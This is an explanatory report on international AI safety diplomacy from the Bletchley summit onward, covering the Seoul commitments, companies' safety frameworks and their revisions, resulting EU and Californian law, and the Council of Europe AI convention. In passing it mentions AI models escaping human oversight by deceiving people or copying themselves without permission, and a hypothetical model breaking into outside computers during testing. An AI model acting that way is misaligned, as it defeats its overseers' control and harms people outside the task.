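# International dialogue on AI safety since the UK summit: which states joined, and whether inclusive forums can produce binding rules

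## The start at Bletchley Park and what makes a rule binding

Governments have met regularly to discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union attended. Further meetings followed in Seoul, Paris, New Delhi, Geneva and Bridgetown, and attendance has grown to more than 160 countries. Almost everything governments have agreed at these meetings is voluntary, so a state that ignores it breaks no law. Binding rules exist in other fields, such as arms control and the protection of the ozone layer, but it is an open question whether forums that admit nearly every state can produce them for AI.

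### Why the UK called a summit

In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested that London host a global summit on the ethics of AI, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). The government acted on the idea only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that the UK could lead such a meeting. He announced the summit in June.

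The UK hosted the summit partly for national standing. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) spoke that month of keeping the country among the world's technology capitals. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the UK has less hold over the AI industry than the United States, less power to shape markets than the EU and less economic weight than China. Hosting is therefore one of its better means of influence.

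Sunak (2023) set out his safety concerns a week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He argued that only the developers were testing AI for safety, and that nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that governments had no shared understanding of the risks and could not work together without one. He also ruled out early legislation, arguing that nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand. So he wanted a common description of the problem and an expert panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to keep it up to date, rather than a treaty.

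The UK government also limited the agenda to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its briefing paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), identified two dangers: misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of human control over advanced systems. The government left bias, misinformation and mass automation to national governments and to international processes already under way.

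### Who received an invitation

As host, the UK government decided whom to invite. It wanted a small number of countries that had already thought about the subject, and a limit of about 100 participants, including companies, academics and civil society, though about 150 came. Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, blamed the size of the venue for "very tough decisions about invitations", as the technology news site UKTN (2023) reported.

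It is hard to establish how the organisers chose which countries to invite. The website Parallel Parliament reproduces two written answers from ministers. In the first, *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, the government said it had considered national security when choosing guests. In the second, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a minister responded to a request for the invitation list by naming broad categories of guest and referring to a list of the organisations that had attended, but gave no criteria. Sunak had spoken of the countries most advanced in using AI, a description that fits the United States, China and Singapore better than Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the three African states present. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) treats the inclusion of such countries as one of the summit's remarkable features. They belong to the Global South,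 the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. No Caribbean or Pacific island state attended, and neither did Russia.

The invitation to China caused the loudest dispute. The government issued it while accusing Beijing of running a spy in the British parliament (Heren, 2023, *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*). Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor and a member of his own party, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that China had used technology to oppress millions and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit (HuffPost UK, *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*). She wanted the UK to work with its allies (Chatham House, 2023, *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda*).

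Ritchie and colleagues write that Sunak's team believed an agreement without China would mean far less, and did not know whether China would come. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, adds that leaving China out would not have slowed its development of AI.

China attended and endorsed the final text. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) took this as proof that the doubters had been wrong. The endorsement disproves the prediction that no agreement with China was possible, but it does not resolve Truss's doubt about compliance, because the text contains hardly any promises that a government could break.

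### What the governments agreed

In the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, the participants accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because developers fail to keep a system in line with human intentions. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They said that the companies that build the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Their joint agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies based on it, though they accepted that those policies might differ. They also agreed to support a network of scientific research and to meet again in 2024. Ritchie and colleagues describe the declaration as the first time that all the leading AI nations had joined in a commitment to address global AI risk.

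The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) sets no limit on any kind of model, no test that a developer must pass, and no consequence for a state that does nothing. It names no body to which anyone reports, and it does not mention military uses. The governments "resolve", "affirm" and "encourage", and the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times, each time leaving a judgement to the states concerned. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* complained of a clear lack of steps towards regulation.

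The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists several stricter ideas from participants. Multiple participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. One suggestion was that developers should, in some circumstances, have to prove a model safe before releasing it, and another was that governments should test models early in training. The participants put all of this off to the next summits, in South Korea and France.

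On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met ten technology companies, without China, India, Brazil or any African state. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of their conclusions, says that testing should take place both before and after a model's release and cover dangers to national security and society. It adds that governments would plan to share the results, where they safely could, with other countries where the model was to be deployed. The statement is as voluntary as the Declaration but more definite than anything in it, since it specifies what to test and when.

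After the summit, the UK opened its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took charge of an international report on the state of the science. New Zealand added its support to the Declaration in October 2024. The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but in 2025 Ritchie and colleagues found that it had yet to legislate.

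### The legal vocabulary

Sunak told the press that every nation represented had "signed" the Declaration. The word is acceptable in everyday English, but in international law signing is a step towards a treaty, and the Declaration is not a treaty.

A **political declaration**, such as the Bletchley Declaration, is a text that governments endorse without taking on a legal duty. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) explains that states often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations and do not intend to bind themselves. A **treaty** creates binding rules, which are duties under international law. For instance, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires states to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

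Whether an instrument binds states at the outset depends on whether they intended it to, not on its title alone. The United Nations, in a note reproduced by its training centre ITCILO, counts declarations among the instruments that can bind states. Parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which its drafters did not mean to be binding, have since become binding as customary law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as law. Lawyers are still working out how to tell whether states intended to bind themselves. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, has made the line between treaties and non-binding agreements the first substantive issue of a current project. Its drafting committee proposed five draft conclusions in June 2026, according to the committee's chair, Fife (2026).

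The other terms are easiest to follow through a single case, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits all nuclear explosions.

- **Consensus rule.** Participants adopt a text only if none of them objects. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which negotiated the test ban, works this way, and India objected. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which votes, and it passed by 158 to 3.
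- **Signature.** The United States signed in September 1996. Where a treaty requires ratification, signature does not yet bind the state. It signals a willingness to go on, and it obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*.
- **Ratification.** This is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound, commonly after its parliament has agreed. The UK and France ratified the test ban in 1998; the US Senate refused in 1999. A state that joins a treaty later usually does so by accession, which has the same legal effect, as the intellectual property agency WIPO notes.
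- **Entry into force.** From this moment the treaty binds the states that have consented to it. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications and entered into force in 1989. The test ban needs those of 44 named states, the United States and China among them, and is still not in force.
- **Verification.** Someone other than the party concerned checks that it is keeping its commitment. The test ban provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world. They have picked up North Korea's nuclear tests, although North Korea never signed.

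### Legal force, precision and enforcement

People often use "binding" to cover three separate properties of a text. A text has legal force if it gives a state a duty under international law. It is precise if its wording makes clear what counts as keeping or breaking the commitment. It is enforceable if somebody can impose consequences on a state that breaks it. A text may have any one of these properties without the others.

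| Text | Legal force | Precision | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article VI (1968) | Binding | Low: good-faith negotiations on disarmament, with no date or number | None specific to the article |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Voluntary | High: strictest controls on missiles able to carry 500 kg over 300 km | None between members; each applies its own export law |
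| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Binding | High: dated cuts for listed chemicals | A compliance procedure, and trade limits against outsiders |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Voluntary | Low | None |

Legal force alone may achieve little, as the disarmament article shows. The Marshall Islands took the UK to the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate, but in 2016 the court dismissed the case because it lacked jurisdiction. The missile guidelines are only a voluntary understanding among supplier states, yet they are specific enough for an official to know which exports call for the greatest restraint. Turning a voluntary text on AI into a treaty would therefore gain little if states weakened the wording in the process.

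### Five questions and two positions

Because forums differ so much, it helps to ask the same questions of each.

1. *Who was in?* What matters is which governments endorsed or signed the result, since some attend and then decline.
2. *Who was out?* Some states refuse and others receive no invitation. The UN has 193 members. At Bletchley Park 28 of them took part in their own name and another 21 only through the EU, which leaves 144 with no representation at all.
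3. *How did the participants decide?* Under a consensus rule the most reluctant state sets the limit. A vote removes that veto, at the risk that the losing side ignores the outcome.
4. *What legal force has the result?* Precision and enforcement need separate answers.
5. *What followed?* A voluntary text may change what governments do, and a treaty may wait for decades.

There are two basic positions on which states should take part. One favours wide forums, for their legitimacy and reach. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) define legitimacy as recognised fairness, representativeness and authority, and grant that universal membership would give decisions the most weight across the world. Participants at Bletchley Park pointed out that countries that cannot afford to build frontier AI will still live with its effects. Yet Natorski (2025) observes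 in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states take part continuously in the main international work on AI governance. Wide membership also has a practical advantage, because developers can avoid a rule that covers few countries by moving elsewhere.

The other position favours small groups because they can agree on more. Velasco and colleagues argue that a large and varied membership makes negotiation more complex and less focused, and they would have a core group govern the most advanced AI. A small group of states can still represent many people. A British minister told the House of Commons that the states behind the Bletchley Declaration represent most of the world's population (Parallel Parliament, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The weakness of this approach is that somebody must decide which countries count as leaders in AI, and those left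 out have little reason to accept the choice.

Which states need to consent to a rule depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from how a handful of companies build their models, an agreement among the states that host those companies could cover most of it, provided that both the United States and China belong. Such an agreement could not cover dangers that come from how people everywhere use the models. The smaller group at Bletchley Park produced a more definite text than the full summit, which seems to favour small groups. But its size may not be the reason, because it was also friendlier, included the companies and did not have to satisfy China.

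## Seoul, May 2024: a small group of states and promises from companies

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit in the series on 21 and 22 May 2024. National leaders met by video link on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. Governments endorsed three texts and companies agreed to a fourth. None is legally binding, and they did not all have the same backers.

| Text | Who backed it | Subject |
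|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration (leaders, 21 May) | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the United States and the EU | General aims for AI governance |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (annex to the Declaration) | The same ten countries and the EU | Cooperation between AI safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (22 May) | The same ten and the EU, with Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates | Severe risks from frontier AI, innovation and access |
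| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (21 May) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai | How companies will manage severe risks |

### Which states took part

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three government texts. In the Declaration, the leaders named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. They acknowledged that AI will affect every state and pledged to include a wide range of participants in later discussions. No African or Latin American government endorsed the Declaration, nor did India or China.

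The ministers' group was larger, and its text is more specific about dangers than the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers said a model could pose a severe risk if it could give meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also recognised that it was their role to set up frameworks for managing such risks at home, but they gave no date.

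The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a risk becomes severe unless someone reduces it. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers themselves expressed only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

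Officials, academics and company representatives from China took part in the ministers' discussions in Seoul, but China is not on the list of countries that endorsed the statement. The UK government gave no reason. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed the Seoul statement but not the earlier declaration. One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, agreed to the separate commitments for companies.

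### The network of AI safety institutes

In the Statement of Intent, the ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* page describes this more firmly, as an agreement to launch a network. The governments suggested that their institutes might share information about models, monitor incidents and build tests together. They also wanted the institutes' methods to be compatible. Otherwise one institute could pass a model that another would fail, and neither government would know whether the model or the test explained the difference.

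The United States hosted the first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Kenya joined without having endorsed the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy had endorsed it but did not join as individual members.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in testing method could change the results. This matters for any future rule because governments cannot enforce a common threshold until their testers can agree on whether a model has crossed it.

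The group has since dropped the word "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Two of its members had already made similar changes in 2025, when the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments still value the network, and the Paris Call of November 2026 relies on it.

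China does not belong to the network, although researchers in Beijing run an institute for AI safety and governance that could be a partner. The institute's director, Zeng Yi, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work on *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing. The report lists the network among the initiatives that the United States has promoted, and recommends a global framework centred on the United Nations. Velasco and colleagues wanted the summit series to consult the network regularly for its technical knowledge, which China would currently have no part in producing.

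### What the companies promised

The companies' text is more precise than anything the governments endorsed at Seoul. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds an unofficial copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text's introduction and eight numbered commitments amount to the following steps.

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Companies should consider the results of outside tests, again as appropriate.
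2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Explain how it chose them, give examples, and monitor how close each model is to crossing one.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold. They might include changing how the model behaves, or protecting its weights, the numerical values that a thief would need in order to run a copy.
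4. Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The company may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".
5. Publish all this in a safety framework by the summit in France in February 2025. Afterwards, report on how the company is carrying it out and on what part outsiders play in checking.

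Anthropic's policy shows how the steps fit together. A model crosses one of its thresholds, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company activated the safeguards for this threshold. According to Anthropic (2026), they include classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. When the company could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway.

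The scheme's weakness is that each company makes every judgement itself. It chooses the threshold, measures the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may withhold commercially sensitive information, and may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. Nobody verifies any of this for the governments that announced the commitments, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty.

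By May 2024, there was already reason to doubt that companies would keep voluntary promises. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by late April, three of them had not yet given the UK's institute pre-release access. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul promises but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped that they would lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

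### How well the companies have kept their word

After the summit, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia also joined, bringing the total to twenty companies. When the deadline passed in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen had failed to meet every part of the promise. It named Meta, Mistral AI and xAI among them.

More frameworks appeared during the year. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published one, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates models. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also records that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. IBM had summarised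 its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but METR does not count either as a framework for severe risks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve developers with frameworks in September 2026.

The summit does not account for all twelve frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had such policies in 2023. But *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the scientific report that Bengio leads, dates more than half of the frameworks to 2025. This suggests that the deadline had some effect.

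The companies promised more than to publish a framework, and the published frameworks vary in what they cover. In a December 2025 review, METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six of the twenty signatories had frameworks with all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR's count does not measure how firm the wording is.

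*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the wording of the twelve frameworks and scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work mainly at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, but did not make clear who would decide. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their own policies.

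Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria are strict for a young industry. They also scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The more telling result is that the median company could triple its score, to 54 per cent, by adopting the best practice of its peers on each criterion.

The Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach if they explain the changes publicly. Zhu tested how well companies explain them by tracing 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions of their frameworks. He found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64 per cent of the changes that mattered, a reader could not learn both what had changed and in which direction from the company's own account. On a more lenient reading, the figure was 30 per cent. Companies were more likely to omit changes that weakened a commitment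 than changes that strengthened one, and xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

Zhu's method calls for some caution. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in another respect, which raises the 75 per cent figure. An AI model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the material independently. Even so, a company that revises its framework without publishing an explanation has not done what it promised at Seoul.

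### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's framework scored highest, and many of the others were based on its 2023 policy. That policy required a set of safeguards for each level of dangerous capability and committed the company to pause development if a model's abilities outpaced the company's ability to make it safe (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this commitment.

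Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not establish that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory trials gave unclear results. Second, governments had become less willing to regulate. Third, the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model against theft by the most capable intelligence services, were probably beyond any single company. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

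Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the developer that stopped will lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic has therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone, but it has made some promises that apply if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. It also publishes safety goals, on which it grades its own progress, and regular reports on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

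A company in a commercial race has an obvious interest in concluding that stopping alone would be useless, and Anthropic accepts that the situation it describes has not yet arisen. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. But whatever Anthropic's motives, a voluntary promise to stop most disadvantages the company that keeps it, and the disadvantage grows with every competitor that has made no such promise.

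It is debatable whether the change breaks the Seoul commitments, and no body has the authority to decide. In Seoul, Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. It now considers instead whether a model's benefits justify its risks. But the signatories reserved the right to change their approach, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. It has also released a marked-up copy of every revision since May 2025, so its retreat is easier to follow than most.

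### How part of the promise became law

By then, lawmakers had taken up part of what the companies promised. The EU's AI Act, negotiated before the Seoul summit, places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, meaning harm on a scale that could affect the whole EU. The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, and Velasco and colleagues write that this code built on commitments from the summits.

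Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies is presumed to meet its duties under the Act, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when that study appeared. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act if it offers such a model in the EU, and must show its compliance in some other way.

In the United States, President Trump revoked the previous administration's federal safety requirements in January 2025, and some states passed their own laws to fill the gap. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law later that year, and New York has passed a comparable law, the RAISE Act. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of safety rules and cases, reproduces the California legislature's finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some reported too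 little. The legislature concluded that reporting had to become compulsory.

| Promise at Seoul | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds for severe risks | Measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached | An account of the thresholds the company uses for catastrophic risk |
| Publish a safety framework | A framework supplied to the EU's AI Office | A framework on the company's website, which it must follow |
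| Explain changes | Every update supplied to the AI Office | The new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| Stop if the risk is too high | Proceed only if the company finds the risk acceptable | No state power to block a release |

Some of the commitments became stricter when they were written into law. At Seoul the companies promised to take account of outside tests where appropriate, while the EU code requires independent evaluation as long as the company can find a qualified assessor. California added a duty to report serious incidents, and it can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework.

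Lawmakers have done less to turn the promise to stop into law. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, SB 53 covers reporting and gives California no authority over deployment. The EU code includes a decision on whether to proceed, but the company initially makes that decision. Lawmakers have mostly written into law the duties that companies were already performing, which were the least burdensome for them.

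The Californian method also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because the law holds each company to its own. Vague wording was already the main fault that Stelling and colleagues found, and they add that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic now covers its legal duties in a separate document, so the authorities may end up enforcing a different text from the one that sets out a company's ambitions. As a modest fix, Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every change to their commitments as well as justify the revision.

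The voluntary text was still a useful first step. It gave lawmakers a format that companies had already tried, which made it harder to argue that the duties were impractical. The uneven record also helped, since California cited it as the reason for making reporting compulsory. Seoul's contribution is uncertain. Anthropic traces the laws partly to its own 2023 policy, which predates the summit, and the EU would have needed a code anyway.

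Turning the promises into law also depended on legislatures that already had power over the companies. The summit neither had nor created such power. Both laws bind companies that operate in their jurisdictions, but neither is a binding rule between states. If California repealed SB 53, no other government could complain that the repeal broke an international obligation.

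## The Council of Europe convention, September 2024: a binding treaty on AI

On 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened, the Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which it called the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council is an organisation of 46 European states, founded in 1949 to uphold human rights, democracy and the rule of law. All 27 EU countries belong to it, but it is separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Unlike anything agreed at Bletchley Park or Seoul, it places legal duties on whoever ratifies it. As of late October 2026, only the EU had ratified it, and it was not in force.

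### The states at the table

The Council had some reason to think it could write rules for more than Europe, because its earlier treaties on cybercrime and data protection had attracted states on other continents. In 2019 it set up a committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. The committee recommended a framework convention, which sets broad principles and lets each government decide how to apply them. Detailed rules seemed premature and might hold back innovation, and more states were likely to accept general rules. A second committee began work on the text in 2022.

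All 46 Council of Europe members took part in negotiating the convention, together with the EU and eleven other states: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. China, India and Russia were absent. The Council had expelled Russia in 2022 for invading Ukraine. No African state took part, and the five Latin American countries were almost the only participants from the Global South.

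The Council of Europe also describes 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry as "actively involved". They could speak in the plenary sessions, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text. Officials defended the exclusion as a way to make drafting quicker and more candid, since delegations' positions had been leaking to the press.

The Council does not publish those positions. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study, reconstructs them largely from interviews. Only the Council's members had a vote, but the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for all EU countries, dominated the talks. The other governments wanted an American signature, so the American delegation could get its way by threatening to withhold it.

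The Commission also slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022, because the EU was still negotiating its own AI Act and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. Serious negotiation began in the spring of 2023 and finished in March 2024.

### How the scope narrowed

The early drafts covered AI systems run by both public authorities and private companies. They gave people specific rights, including human review of a system's decisions, and set out levels of risk, the highest of which could lead to a ban. The negotiators had removed all of this by July 2023, when the committee published a new draft. Fewer companies came to the plenary sessions after that. Hoxtell found that companies had recognized early that the treaty would create no new direct duties for them.

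The United States led the opposition to rules for companies. Its negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Congress had not settled its own approach, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. A wider treaty would have committed the administration to more than it had the power to deliver. Canada, Japan and the UK supported the American position.

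The argument was mainly about whether the treaty should cover companies by default. The Americans wanted to leave them out unless a state chose to include them, while the Commission wanted to include them unless a state chose to exempt them. Under the Commission's version, a government that wanted to spare its companies would have had to exempt them openly from a human rights treaty, which the Americans were keen to avoid. The Americans largely won, though the Commission secured a requirement that each state declare how it will deal with companies.

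The two sides reversed positions on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it because any government might later apply to join, and they reasoned that countries such as China would then have to accept limits on their security agencies or stay out. But EU governments had insisted on keeping security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States eventually gave way. The final text therefore exempts national security, as the EU needed, alongside an exemption that the United States needed.

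A smaller dispute was about research. Civil society groups wanted obligations from the design stage onwards, arguing that developers could otherwise build harmful systems without scrutiny. Governments generally resisted this because they feared it would stifle innovation. They preferred to regulate AI at the point of use.

The main argument for these compromises was that more states would join the treaty. The Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, considered broad participation more important than an ambitious text. They lost little by compromising, because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU regardless of the treaty. Campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch replied that most of the risks to human rights come from the private sector, so a treaty that exempted companies would be largely symbolic.

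### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe (2024) convention has 36 articles. It applies to any kind of AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not mention frontier AI or limit how powerful a model can be. Article 3 sets out whose systems it covers.

A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. A firm that sorts asylum claims for an interior ministry is therefore covered in the same way as the ministry.

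A party "shall address risks and impacts" from other companies as well, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway has chosen to apply the obligations and Ukraine to take other measures, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act.

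Hoxtell describes the result as an exemption for most private activity. This slightly overstates it, because a party that did nothing about companies would break the treaty. But the minimum is low, since the official explanatory report accepts voluntary measures and does not require new legislation.

A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. An intelligence agency that used AI to follow suspects, for example, would still have to respect human rights law, as it already must. The convention does not cover national defence, so it does not apply to an army's targeting software.

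The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Within this scope, the parties must protect principles such as privacy, equality and human dignity. These principles apply existing human rights to AI without creating new ones. The more practical duties concern risk and remedies.

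Article 16 requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks of AI systems. The measures must account for how severe and likely the harm is, and continue throughout a system's life. They must include monitoring, written records and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Each party must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or ban, but only where the party itself considers those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

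Articles 14 and 15 deal with people harmed by an AI system. If a welfare office relies on AI to refuse someone a benefit, and the refusal significantly affects her rights, the state must ensure that the office documents the system, that she can learn enough to contest the decision, and that she can complain to a competent authority. But the underlying duty to provide remedies applies only to the extent that the state's other international obligations require them and its legal system allows them.

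Such qualifications appear throughout the text. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs thirteen times, compared with five in the much shorter Bletchley Declaration. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, a commentary by British barristers, describes the language as largely that of encouragement rather than of "precisely drawn legal rights". The convention is designed to have legal force, but its wording is imprecise.

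The convention leaves enforcement mostly to the parties. Under Article 26, each must have an independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance at home. Each must also report within two years, and periodically after that, to the Conference of the Parties, where all the states that have joined meet. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help to settle disputes, but it cannot fine a party or order it to change its law. Any party may leave at about three months' notice.

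The Conference could make the rules stricter over time, since it may propose amendments and the preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues. But an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so any one party could block it.

### A frontier model that fails a safety test

To see how far these duties reach, suppose that the convention is in force and that a company in one of the member countries, not working for the government, trains a frontier model. Before release, its staff test whether the model can help someone make a virus more dangerous. The model fails the test because its answers would be useful for this.

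While the model remains in the laboratory, the research exemption probably applies, because a test on a closed system is unlikely to interfere with anyone's rights. The exemption might not apply if the company had used patients' records without permission, or if the model had broken into outside computers during the test. The convention does not define "made available for use", so it is also unclear whether the exemption still applies if the company keeps the model from the public but lets its own employees work with it.

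One duty applies despite the exemption. Article 25 requires the parties to exchange, "as appropriate", useful information about significant risks to human rights, including those that have arisen in research. A government that knew of the failed test would therefore have reason to warn the others. But the convention does not oblige the company to tell its government, so the government may never learn of the result unless national law requires a report.

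If the company then decides to release the model, the state's declaration about private companies becomes important.

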